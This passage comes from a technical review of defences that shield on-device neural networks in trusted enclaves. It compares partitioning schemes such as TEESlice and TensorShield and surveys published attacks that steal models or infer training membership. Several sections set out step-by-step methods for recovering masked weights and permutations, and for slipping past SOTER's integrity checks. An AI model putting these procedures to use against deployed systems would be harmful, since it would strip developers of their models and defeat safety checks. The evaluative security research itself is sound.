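The table shows the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues divide the copy's accuracy by the accuracy the same attacker achieves against a fully shielded model, then average this ratio over three networks and four image datasets.

| Defence | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Average multiple, all 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% | 4.28 |
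| DarkneTZ | 41.6% | 70.1% | 63.7% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | 46.5% | 78.0% | 72.2% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | 47.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | 50.8% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | 56.4% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 4.28 |
| Whole model in the enclave | 10.7% | 15.4% | 10.9% | 1.00 |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 3.76 to 3.92 for the existing designs, compared with 4.24 for no protection. That range leaves out Serdab and ShadowNet, which did worse. Even SOTER, the best of the five on average, removed only about 16% of the advantage a thief gains from an unprotected model.

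These multiples depend on how many queries the thief can make, since a thief with more labels also does better against a fully shielded model. They also depend on the task. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the models sort into four groups, the thief reached 45 to 49% accuracy with the whole model shielded, so the multiple for an unprotected model was only about 2.

Membership inference was less successful, though it usually beat the 50% expected from guessing.

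| Defence | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Average multiple, all 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ | 63.3% | 81.1% | 78.6% | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 72.2% | 82.9% | 81.3% | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | 71.3% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 63.4% | 76.3% | 50.1% | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | 81.2% | 83.7% | 81.1% | 1.39 |
| Whole model in the enclave | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

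The introduction again gives a narrower range, 1.16 to 1.28, compared with 1.36 without protection. On average, SOTER removed more than half of the attacker's advantage. It removed nearly all of it on VGG16 with CIFAR-100, but much less on ResNet18.

DarkneTZ's result is the most surprising, because its paper reported that hiding the last layer cut the attack's precision to about 50%. The attacker in that paper tried to work around the missing layer, but this one trains a substitute for it. A few labels are enough to do this because the last layer is a simple classifier on top of features that the attacker can compute exactly. The exposed layers still carry traces of the training pictures, and the substitute turns those traces into confidence scores.

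The victim models in the membership test had also memorised their training data thoroughly. ResNet18 classified 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures correctly but only 61.7% of new ones. As in DarkneTZ's own tests, a model that generalised better leaked less. VGG16 scored 89.3% on new UTKFace pictures, and with DarkneTZ protecting it, the attack was right just 52.8% of the time.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, adds two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19. Over all 20 cases, the stealing multiples ranged from 3.85 to 4.56, against 4.57 for an unprotected model. There were a few exceptions. For example, when Magnitude protected ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, close to the 12.1% for full shielding. But with the same defence and dataset, the copy of ResNet18 reached 89.9%. The ResNet34 copy may have trained badly,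 and a developer couldn't count on that happening again.

### Why moving the cut doesn't solve it

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which developers work. Developers usually train all of a public model on private data and only then decide which layers to hide. By then the private data have changed every weight, including those left exposed. The hidden layers started from public values, and early layers especially tend to change little in retraining, so their public versions are close substitutes. This would explain why Serdab's four hidden layers made so little difference.

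An obvious response is to hide more. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the enclave's share step by step and repeated the attacks, looking for the cheapest configuration $C$ whose risk is within some tolerance $\Delta$ of full shielding:

$$C^* = \arg\min_C \, \text{Cost}(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|\text{Risk}(C) - \text{Risk}_{\text{full}}\big| < \Delta .$$

Cost is the percentage of the network's arithmetic that the enclave has to do. ShadowNet is not in the table because it has no setting that adjusts this percentage.

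| What the enclave hides | Share needed against stealing | Share needed against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82.1% | 16.5% |
| Shallow layers | 94.9% | 68.5% |
| Largest weights | 90.6% | 56.1% |
| Random middle layers | 95.4% | 42.3% |

If an enclave is 30 times slower than a GPU, the figure that Zhang and colleagues use, doing 82.1% of the work inside it makes the model about 25 times slower, so a developer might as well hide everything. DarkneTZ's idea works much better against membership inference. On average, the deep layers take the least computation to hide, though the enclave needs to hold more of them than the single layer in the test.

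The results behind these averages vary widely. To protect AlexNet from model stealing by hiding deep layers, the enclave had to do all the computation for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but only 39.4% for the other two datasets. To protect VGG16 from membership inference by hiding random middle layers, it had to do 33.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues found no rule that predicts these numbers, so a developer has to run the attacks on each new model, and again after retraining it on different data.

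### What crosses the boundary

This attack uses only exposed weights and predicted labels, but a phone's owner can also read the data that pass in and out of the enclave. Li and colleagues point out that if the enclave hides a single convolutional layer, and its inputs and outputs are visible, the owner can find its weights by solving linear equations. The same is true of a fully connected layer, which computes

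$$y = Wx + b .$$

Each output of a linear layer $y = Wx+b$ depends on $d$ weights and one bias, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so $d+1$ independent pairs of $x$ and $y$ determine all the layer's weights and biases. A layer with 512 inputs needs 513 pairs. A ReLU inside the enclave slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, because every positive output is still the exact value of $Wx+b$.

An attacker can't solve for a block of several hidden layers this directly. But the input-output pairs still help train a substitute, because each contains thousands of numbers, while a label only names a class. With Serdab's layout on a phone, the owner chooses the picture and sees the fourth layer's full output. The model-stealing results for designs with unmasked traffic therefore probably make the defence look stronger than it is.

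### How much of this applies to Yerbabuena and PPFL

The survey by Li and colleagues lists Serdab as a system for hiding a user's input from a cloud server, so the test measured it against a goal it was not built for. The same caution applies to Yerbabuena, which leaves the BackNet readable by design, so stealing those layers does not defeat any protection it was meant to provide.

The result still matters for Yerbabuena, because its security depends on keeping the FrontNet secret. If the customer started from a public model, a cloud administrator can use the public layers in place of the FrontNet, as in the first step of the attack. Yerbabuena's authenticated encryption makes the second step harder. Serdab's results suggest that public layers make a good substitute after a little training, at least for classification. These experiments don't test whether the public layers are close enough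 to the FrontNet for an attacker to turn an intermediate representation back into a picture. Hiding the FrontNet also can't be relied on to protect sensitive training data, since most of the trained weights are in the BackNet.

PPFL is more directly exposed, because a client at the end of training has almost the same access as the attacker in the DarkneTZ case. It can see every layer but the last and can query the model for labels. PPFL's own membership test didn't include an attacker who trains a replacement for the last layer.

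The attack might work less well on PPFL. PPFL trains its layers one at a time on many clients' data, so they may memorise less than the heavily overfitted models in this test. The public model would hardly matter, though, because the attacker has only one layer to fill in. Model stealing is also less of a concern, since PPFL mainly aims to protect the clients' data, and this attack does not recover the gradients that PPFL hides during training.

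### Partitioning before training

If private data affect every weight that training changes, a developer can limit their spread by choosing in advance which weights to train. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) took this approach before Zhang and colleagues published their attack. It uses the early layers of a public network as a fixed feature extractor and retrains only the last layers, which go into an SGX enclave. One of its examples is a company that installs face recognition on its employees' laptops. If someone steals a laptop, the exposed layers contain nothing about the employees, because those layers were never trained on their photographs.

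Accuracy can suffer because the retrained layers can only combine features that the public network already extracts. Schlögl and Böhme report accuracy close to that of a fully retrained model, while Zhang and colleagues measured an average loss of 34%. Differences between the tests may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues retrained only one layer, while Schlögl and Böhme retrained several. For recognising indoor scenes, Schlögl and Böhme also tried a feature extractor trained on pictures of places, which suits the task better than a general one.

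TEESlice, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds private layers throughout the network instead of only at the end. The public model, called the backbone, stays fixed. Small private layers called slices run alongside it and adjust its intermediate representations. In simplified form, the output at layer $i$ becomes

$$h_i = L_i(h_{i-1}) + \sum_p \alpha_p^i \, A_p^i(h_p),$$

where $L_i$ is the backbone layer, $A_p^i$ is a slice that carries information from layer $p$ to layer $i$, and $\alpha_p^i$ is a number that sets the slice's influence. The developer builds the model as follows:

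1. Add a slice between every two backbone layers that are fewer than three layers apart. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
2. Train the slices and their $\alpha$ values on the private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for wrong answers.
3. Remove every slice whose $\alpha$ is below 0.05.
4. Measure the accuracy. If it is within 1% of an ordinary model's, remove the slices with the smallest $\alpha$ and retrain. If not, retrain without removing any. Repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

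On the device, the enclave runs the surviving slices and the backbone's non-linear functions, while the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers. The slices affect every later computation, so the enclave must mask the data it sends to the GPU. Otherwise the owner could collect the slices' inputs and outputs and solve for their weights.

### Does TEESlice deliver what it promises?

Zhang and colleagues claim that TEESlice is as secure as shielding the whole model, has less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partitions, and loses no accuracy.

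The security claim has the best support. Membership inference did no better than guessing in any of the 12 cases. Copies of the model were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made under full shielding. On CIFAR-100 they were less accurate than under full shielding, but on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 they reached 30.9% instead of 14.6%. Part of that difference comes from the type of network the attacker trains, since accuracy fell to 20.7% when the attacker used VGG16 for the copy, as in the fully shielded case. Zhang and colleagues also tried between 50 and 30,000 queries and found no statistically significant difference from full shielding.

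The design is a better reason for confidence than these tests. The exposed weights are already public, so an attacker learns nothing about the private data from seeing them again. The one small exception is the arrangement of the slices, which pruning chooses using private data. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew this arrangement and found that it gave no consistent advantage. The security still depends on the masks and the enclave.

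TEESlice reduces overhead less than the paper's comparison suggests for a developer who is worried only about membership inference. It does 4.95% of the arithmetic in the enclave on average. The earlier designs need 82 to 95% to stop model stealing, which is 17 to 19 times as much. But hiding deep layers to stop membership inference needs only 16.5%, or about three times as much as TEESlice, and the paper leaves this figure out of the comparison.

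The amount of arithmetic also doesn't fully determine running time. On a desktop with SGX and a GPU, only 40% of TEESlice's running time went on the slices. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36%, and the backbone's non-linear functions took 21%. The table gives pictures processed per second, with TEESlice's range over the four collections.

| Original network | Whole model in the enclave | TEESlice | No protection |
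|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 41–86 | 495 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice is 18 times faster than full shielding on average. Most of that average speedup comes from VGG16. TEESlice always used ResNet18 as its backbone, so the VGG16 comparison also includes the benefit of switching to a network that runs about five times faster in the enclave. When both used ResNet18, TEESlice was roughly six to nine times faster than full shielding, but more than four times slower than running the model unprotected.

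These times leave out the preparation of the masks. Each mask works only once, and removing it requires a correction that takes as much arithmetic to compute as the layer. The developer can compute the corrections elsewhere and send them to the phone in batches. Reviewers of the paper worried about what would happen when a heavily used phone ran out of corrections. Zhang and colleagues replied that the phone could request more before then. This would work, but a heavily used phone would need a regular connection to the developer.

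Accuracy fell by 0.34% on average, not counting AlexNet, which improved because the ResNet18 backbone is a stronger network. The losses were larger when the original was also a ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy dropped from 79.9% to 76.8%, more than the 1% loss the pruning procedure is supposed to allow. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but with so few models, the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

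### The need for a public backbone

All four datasets in these tests contain everyday photographs or faces, which suit a backbone trained on general pictures. A developer working with medical scans or radar signals might find no public model with useful features. The slices would then have to learn more of the task, and more of them would remain in the enclave after pruning. TEESlice offers little to a company whose most valuable asset is a large model it trained from scratch, because that model has no public part to expose.

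Language models seem a better fit because developers often adapt a public one by adding small trainable matrices to its fixed weights, a method called LoRA. Those matrices could serve as the slices. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART, an older language model, with three classification tasks. Attackers' copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% under full shielding and 81.5% with no protection. Li and colleagues extended the method to large language models with LoRA and report the same level of protection as full shielding.

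### Choosing what to hide in a finished model

TEESlice can't help a developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, look for the parts of such a model that are most worth hiding. They choose among tensors, the individual arrays of weights that make up the layers, and score tensor $k$ by

$$I_k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i^k}\,\Delta w_i^k}_{\text{effect on the loss}} \times \underbrace{\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(M^k_{\text{victim}}),\, f(M^k_{\text{public}})\big)\Big)}_{\text{distance from the public model}} .$$

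The first factor measures how much the training updates $\Delta w_i^k$ reduced the loss, averaged over the tensor's $n$ weights. The second compares the two models' heat maps, $f$, which show the parts of a picture each model relies on at that tensor. A tensor scores low if its heat map resembles the public model's, because an attacker could get a similar tensor by downloading the public model.

TensorShield then hides the highest-scoring tensors, simulates a theft, and adjusts the selection until the stolen copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than under full shielding. To save time, it judges each simulated theft by how quickly the copy learns at the start. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough, whereas hiding the last four layers was not, even though they contain more than 85% of the weights. Across all tests, Sun and colleagues report that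 model stealing achieved 1.03 times its accuracy under full shielding, and membership inference 1.00 times.

This approach automatically searches for which parts of each model to hide, instead of relying on guesswork. But the search adds protection until one particular attack fails, and the evaluation then uses much the same attack, so good scores are to be expected. Most of the exposed weights were still trained on private data, and a better attack might exploit them.

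The data passing between the hidden and exposed parts of the model is a more immediate concern. To save time, TensorShield masks only the intermediate representations that reveal membership, and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 it masked none. The phone's owner could then record a hidden tensor's inputs and outputs and, if the tensor is a single linear layer, solve for its weights. The simulated attack doesn't try this because it uses only exposed weights and labels.

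TensorShield's speed advantage also depends on the size of the pictures. On a HiKey 960 board with its secure memory enlarged to 64 MB, ResNet18 took 0.30 seconds per CIFAR-100 picture with the whole model in the enclave and 0.12 seconds with TensorShield. On the larger pictures of Tiny ImageNet, the times were 3.8 seconds with the whole model in the enclave and 0.86 seconds with TensorShield. For an app that classifies one small picture at a time, saving less than 0.2 seconds hardly seems worth a weaker guarantee.

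Other designs run two networks side by side. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes TBNet, in which a secure network in the enclave receives knowledge from a network outside. Only the final answer leaves the enclave, so the device's owner cannot collect intermediate outputs from the hidden part. In MirrorNet, a small monitor in the enclave corrects the output of a less accurate network outside. Li and colleagues object that MirrorNet's outer network still leaks some private information, as the older partitions do.

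Hiding many small pieces of a model is harder on the cheapest hardware. Microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), and even a partitioned model needs a complete inference program inside the enclave. The processor also stalls each time execution enters or leaves the enclave, so the finely divided partitions that protect the most are the slowest to run.

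## Can masking the exposed layers make them safe?

TEESlice masks the numbers that pass between the enclave and the GPU, so that the phone's owner can't read them. Other systems mask the weights too, so that nearly all of a model's arithmetic can run on the owner's GPU without giving the owner a usable copy. Masking data works very well if the enclave uses each mask only once. Masking weights has proved much less secure, and attacks in three papers from 2026 broke many of the fast schemes.

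### Slalom and single-use masks

Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* (2018) was the early model for these systems. It relies on the multiplication in a layer being linear, so that $W(x+r) = Wx + Wr$. To get $Wx$ from the GPU without showing it $x$, the enclave takes three steps:

1. Mask: it picks a random vector $r$ and sends $x + r$.
2. Offload: the GPU returns $W(x+r)$.
3. Restore: the enclave subtracts $Wr$, which it has worked out beforehand, and is left with $Wx$.

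Non-linear functions such as ReLU can't be split this way, so the enclave computes them and masks the result again for the next layer.

For perfect secrecy, the system converts all values to whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime $P$. Suppose, for a small example, that $P = 11$, with a single weight of 3, an input of 4 and a mask of 9. The enclave adds the mask to the input, $4 + 9 = 13$, and sends the GPU the remainder, 2. The GPU returns $3 \times 2 = 6$. The stored correction is $3 \times 9 = 27$, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the enclave computes $6 - 5 = 1$. This is correct because $3 \times 4 = 12$ also leaves 1. If the enclave picks the mask uniformly at random, the GPU is equally likely to see any of the eleven possible remainders, whatever the input was, so no amount of computing power can recover the input from the masked value.

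The GPU might also return wrong answers. Slalom checks them with Freivalds' algorithm, as the survey *From Models to Services* (2026) explains. The enclave keeps a secret random vector $s$ and the product $s^\top W$. When the GPU returns $Y$ as its answer for $WX$, the enclave tests whether

$$s^\top Y = (s^\top W)X.$$

A wrong answer passes the check with probability at most $1/P$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, the check takes about 18,000 multiplications per input, compared with nearly 59 million for computing the product.

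Slalom lets a hospital hide a scan from a cloud provider, but it doesn't help a developer hide a model from a phone's owner, because the GPU holds the weights $W$ unmasked.

### Disguising the weights

Later systems change the weights before putting them on the GPU and have the enclave correct the results. In the table, $\mu$ is a secret number and $\Pi$ is a secret permutation that reorders a vector's entries.

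| System | What the GPU holds | What the enclave sends | How the enclave restores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | $\mu W$ | $x$ | Divides by $\mu$ |
| ShadowNet | Convolution filters, shuffled and rescaled | $x + r$ | Subtracts the effect of $r$, then undoes the shuffling and rescaling |
| TransLinkGuard | $W\Pi^\top$ | $\Pi(x+r)$ | Subtracts $Wr$ |

TransLinkGuard is for transformers, and in most steps it keeps the weights and the data in matching secret orders, so the permutations cancel without the enclave's help. At one point in each layer the orders don't match, and the enclave has to rearrange the data for the next weight matrix. The owner can see the data going into the enclave, and without the mask $r$ could work out the permutation by comparing them with the data coming out.

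These disguises preserve much of the structure of the original weights. If SOTER's secret number is 3, the weights 2 and −1 become 6 and −3, and their ratio is unchanged. Shuffling only moves weights around. An attacker can exploit this when the developer has fine-tuned a public model, because fine-tuning usually changes the direction of each weight vector only a little. *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper by Pengli Wang and others, presents an attack called ArrowMatch that pairs each disguised vector with the public vector closest to it in direction. This undoes the shuffling, and the attack then uses a small amount of labelled data to correct the lengths. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness in ShadowNet, which exposes some information about its masks to the GPU to save time.

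### Why systems reuse their masks

As with TEESlice's masks, computing the correction $Wr$ takes as much arithmetic as computing $Wx$, so an enclave that did this for a fresh mask on every request could just as easily compute $Wx$ itself, without the GPU.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the problem using LLaMA-3 8B and TransLinkGuard's protocol on an Intel server with SGX. The matrix that needs a correction takes up 224 MB per layer in the required number format, and multiplying by it takes the enclave more than 70 milliseconds. Across 32 layers, that is over two seconds per token. After a 128-token prompt, the user would wait 187 seconds for the first word.

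The obvious shortcut is to store a few masks $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with their corrections $Wr_1, \dots, Wr_K$, and mix them with new random coefficients each time:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i r_i, \qquad Wr = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\,(Wr_i).$$

With ten stored masks, the memory per layer falls from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, the time to 0.23 milliseconds, and the wait for the first word to 3.6 seconds. The number of masks has to stay small because an enclave with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 for each layer of this model, even if it stored nothing else. If it used each mask only once, they would run out after 56 tokens.

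### Two stored masks and a plane

The mixed masks look random, but they aren't random enough. Suppose the enclave handles vectors of three numbers and has stored two masks, $r_1 = (1, 0, 2)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1, 1)$. Every mask it can make has the form

$$a\,r_1 + b\,r_2 = (a,\; b,\; 2a+b).$$

However it picks $a$ and $b$, the third number is twice the first plus the second. All the noise lies in one plane.

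An attacker who knows neither mask can find this plane by running the same input three times. Here the input is $(5, 3, 4)$.

| Run | $a$ and $b$ | Noise | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | (1, 2, 4) | (6, 5, 8) |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | (3, 1, 7) | (8, 4, 11) |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | (2, 5, 9) | (7, 8, 13) |

Subtracting the first observation from the other two cancels the input and leaves $(2, -1, 3)$ and $(1, 3, 5)$. Both are differences between masks, so both lie in the plane, and together they determine it. The direction perpendicular to the plane is $(2, 1, -1)$. Its dot product with the first observation is $12 + 5 - 8 = 9$, and the other two observations also give 9. The unmasked input gives the same value, $10 + 3 - 4 = 9$. The attacker now knows this weighted sum of the input's entries exactly, and can get the same sum for any later input from a single run.

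In a real model, much more than one fact out of three is exposed. The vectors in LLaMA-3 8B have 14,336 entries, and ten stored masks cover only ten dimensions, so the other 14,326 dimensions carry no noise.

### Unlocking a language model, one layer at a time

Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover TransLinkGuard's permutations. Their attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including what goes into it, and knows the protocol but not the keys. For each layer, the attack goes as follows:

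1. Send the enclave a vector of zeros. It returns $\Pi r$, which is pure noise. With ten stored masks, about ten such queries reveal the whole space the noise can occupy.
2. Build a filter $C$, a matrix that turns every vector in that space into zero.
3. Send a vector with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. The enclave returns the same vector shuffled, plus noise. The filter removes the noise and leaves one column of $C$, and the number of that column is the place to which the permutation moved the first entry.
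4. Repeat step 3 for every other place.

The attacker can then put the weights back in order. The same procedure recovers the layer's other permutation, which sets the order of its output for the next layer. The table gives the time a simple single-threaded program needed to recover one layer's secrets.

| Model | Length of the masked vector | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
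| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At this rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours. The recovered copy scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the enclave. Unlike ArrowMatch, this attack needs no public model, so it also threatens models trained from scratch.

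The attack worked every time with ten noise samples but recovered nothing useful with fewer. Storing more masks only lengthened the attack in proportion to the number of masks. Mixing a random subset of the masks each time made the attacker need more samples, but the attack still reached 100% success. An attacker who doesn't know how many masks there are can keep sampling until new samples stop adding new dimensions.

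These experiments used simulations of the protocol. The simulated TransLinkGuard used stored masks because Saini and colleagues argue that any practical version would have to. A version that made fresh masks every time would resist the attack but would run at the speeds given above.

Saini and colleagues point out that watching for suspicious queries, such as repeated zeros, would leave the flaw in place. It might not even slow the attacker down much, because everything here is linear. The owner could use the model normally, log around 14,350 runs with sufficiently varied inputs, then add and subtract those runs in combinations whose inputs cancel to zero. The same combinations of the enclave's outputs are pure noise, as in step 1. Other combinations give the vectors for step 3.

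Saini and colleagues suggest having a trusted server send the device batches of single-use masks with their corrections, which is also how TEESlice gets its masks. This fixes the flaw, but each token would use about 2.4 MB of masks for LLaMA-3 8B, so a phone generating ten tokens a second would need about 24 MB of new masks every second.

### Getting past SOTER's integrity checks

SOTER also uses stored vectors to catch a GPU that returns wrong answers. An attacker might tamper with results to get around a safety filter or force a particular misclassification. At the start, the enclave makes ten challenge vectors and computes the right answer to each. During use, it combines the vectors with random coefficients to make a new challenge, which it hides among the genuine data it sends to the GPU. Because the layer is linear, the enclave can work out the right answer from the ten stored ones.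 The check works only if the attacker can't tell a challenge from genuine data.

The challenges all lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while genuine data from unrelated inputs generally do not. Saini and colleagues' attacker collects everything the enclave sends during two separate groups of just over ten runs each. The directions common to both groups are those of the challenges. The attacker then computes correctly on every vector in that space and tampers with the rest. In the simulations, this worked every time once the attacker had enough runs.

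For this test, Saini and colleagues drew the genuine data at random from a normal distribution. Data in a real network tend to share some directions, such as a common average, and the attacker would find these along with the challenges. The attacker would then have to tell the two apart, or leave some genuine data untouched to be safe. This attack doesn't work on Slalom's check, because its secret vector never leaves the enclave and there is no challenge to recognise.

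### ArrowCloak's shared direction

The *Game of Arrows* paper also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions of the weight vectors as well as their lengths and order. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each weight vector $w_i$:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

with $p_i$ and $q_i$ secret numbers, and then shuffles the results. The enclave can correct the GPU's output cheaply because it needs only one extra product per input, the input times $v$. Against ArrowMatch, the defence brought the attacker down almost to black-box level.

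Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke it with an attack called ArrowRevelio. The attacker needs the disguised weights and the exact public model that the developer started from. There is no need to query the protected model or to have any training data. The attack has four steps:

1. Find $v$. Every vector has moved along the same line, so that line stands out when the attacker looks at the whole matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, picks out the direction in which the vectors vary most.
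2. Remove that direction from both the disguised and the public vectors.
3. Match what is left of each disguised vector with what is left of a public one, choosing the one-to-one matching that gives the greatest total similarity.
4. For each matched pair, estimate $p_i$ and the amount of $v$, then undo both.

The estimate of $v$ was off by at most 0.032 degrees in any layer of the three classifiers. ArrowCloak seems unable to avoid this weakness, because a mask has to be large to hide the direction of each vector, but a large mask is easy to find in the matrix as a whole.

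The attack matched at least 99.92% of the vectors correctly in all six combinations of model and task. The table shows how well the copies then worked, where "agreement" is how often the copy and the original gave the same answer.

| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, positive or negative reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
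| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The copy of a fourth model, which outlines polyps in medical images, was almost as good, with 98.35% agreement. The other two combinations, an image generator fine-tuned on two different collections, gave the weakest results. The generator's copies drew the same main subject as the original but differed in accessories, backgrounds and outlines. An attack on BERT took about 12 seconds.

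The attack depends on having the right public model. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker an independently trained GPT-2, the attack matched 0.09% of the vectors, and the copy's accuracy was 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. A developer who trained a model from scratch is therefore safe from this attack. But an attacker can easily pick the right model from a set of public candidates, because it gives a far clearer match.

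ArrowCloak came with an argument that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. In LWE, the attacker sees a random matrix $A$ and the vector

$$b = As + e \bmod q,$$

and has to find the secret $s$ despite the small random errors $e$. ArrowCloak's designers showed that their own equation can be written in this form, with the changes made by fine-tuning as the errors. Liu and colleagues object that this is the wrong way round. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Plenty of easy problems can be written as special cases of hard ones. They also found that the conversion to whole numbers leaves the two sides of the equation on different scales, and that the matrix and the errors both depend on the private weights, whereas LWE needs them to be independent. MOSAIC, a July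 2026 preprint by Chiang and others, also criticises the argument but doesn't recover any weights.

An obvious fix is to use more secret directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose weight vectors here have 768 dimensions. The last column compares the enclave's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the enclave.

| Secret directions | Vectors matched | Agreement with the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
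|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the copy performs no better than chance, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU.

### The limits of cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues asked whether combining the existing tricks would help. They found that the weight disguises in seven published systems, SOTER, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak among them, use just four operations: changing a few scattered weights, adding a mask built from a few directions, rescaling the weight vectors and shuffling them. Any cheap combination of the four, in any order, can be rewritten as

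$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi,$$

where $S$ holds the scattered changes, $L$ is the mask built from a few directions, $D$ rescales and $\Pi$ shuffles. That much is a theorem. It means that an attack on this one formula covers every scheme in the family.

None of the four operations hides the directions of the weight vectors for long. Rescaling and shuffling don't affect the directions, $S$ changes too few entries to matter, and $L$ disturbs only a few dimensions. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses a public model, a set of labelled examples less than 1% the size of the training set, and at least four differently disguised copies of the same weights.

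Many systems change their keys regularly to stop an attacker from building up observations under one key. But the weights underneath stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another masked copy of them, and comparing the copies reveals the masks. Suppose the mask has two directions, and the attacker takes 32 vectors from each of two copies. If both sets come from the same 32 original vectors, all 64 together span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the originals and two for each mask. Every mismatched vector adds one more. The attacker swaps vectors until the number of dimensions reaches its minimum, which aligns the two copies without either key. With four aligned copies, the attacker can solve for the masks and subtract them. The attacker then uses the public model to recover the original order and replace the scattered weights, and corrects the rest with a short round of training.

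The table shows the stolen copies' average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. The models were a ViT, BERT and two Qwen2.5 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, LoRO adds a low-rank mask to them, and TSQP rescales them.

| Protection | Copy's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
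| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four operations together | 90.0% |
| No protection | 91.1% |
| Attacker has only the public model and the labelled examples | 62.5% |

Combining the operations barely helped. Each result comes from a single run, but repeated runs would be unlikely to change the conclusion because the gaps between the protected and unprotected models are so small and the gap to the last row is so large. Zhou and colleagues tested the weight disguises, not the complete systems, and they didn't test SOTER's. They also kept the scattered changes the same in every copy. They describe a modified attack for systems that refresh those changes too, but give no measurements.

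Their proposed repair blends the weight vectors, so that each exposed vector combines two originals, and does the same to the rows of the matrix. Against Collapse, the copies' average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about what an attacker achieves without the disguised weights. But on one task with the smaller Qwen model, the copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for an attacker with only the public model. Zhou and colleagues used the attack as they had designed it for the older schemes, and they explicitly make no general claim of security. An attacker who knew about the blending would presumably look for pairs of public vectors instead of single ones.

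The repair takes about as long as ArrowCloak, roughly 0.9 seconds for one of BERT's twelve blocks. The GPU accounts for only about 5 milliseconds of that, and nearly all the rest is spent preparing data, moving it and restoring the results. The prototype uses Python and a slow connection between the enclave and the GPU, so a better implementation could be much faster. A developer should still compare any masking scheme with simply running the model in the enclave, because a scheme that reduces arithmetic may not reduce the total time.

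### Masks with a proof behind them

All three attacks exploit a secret that the enclave uses more than once. Zhou and colleagues note that adding a completely random matrix $R$ to the weights would be secure, but the enclave would have to compute $R$ times the input to correct the result, which is as much work as it offloaded. Any correction that takes little computation has some structure, which the attacks target.

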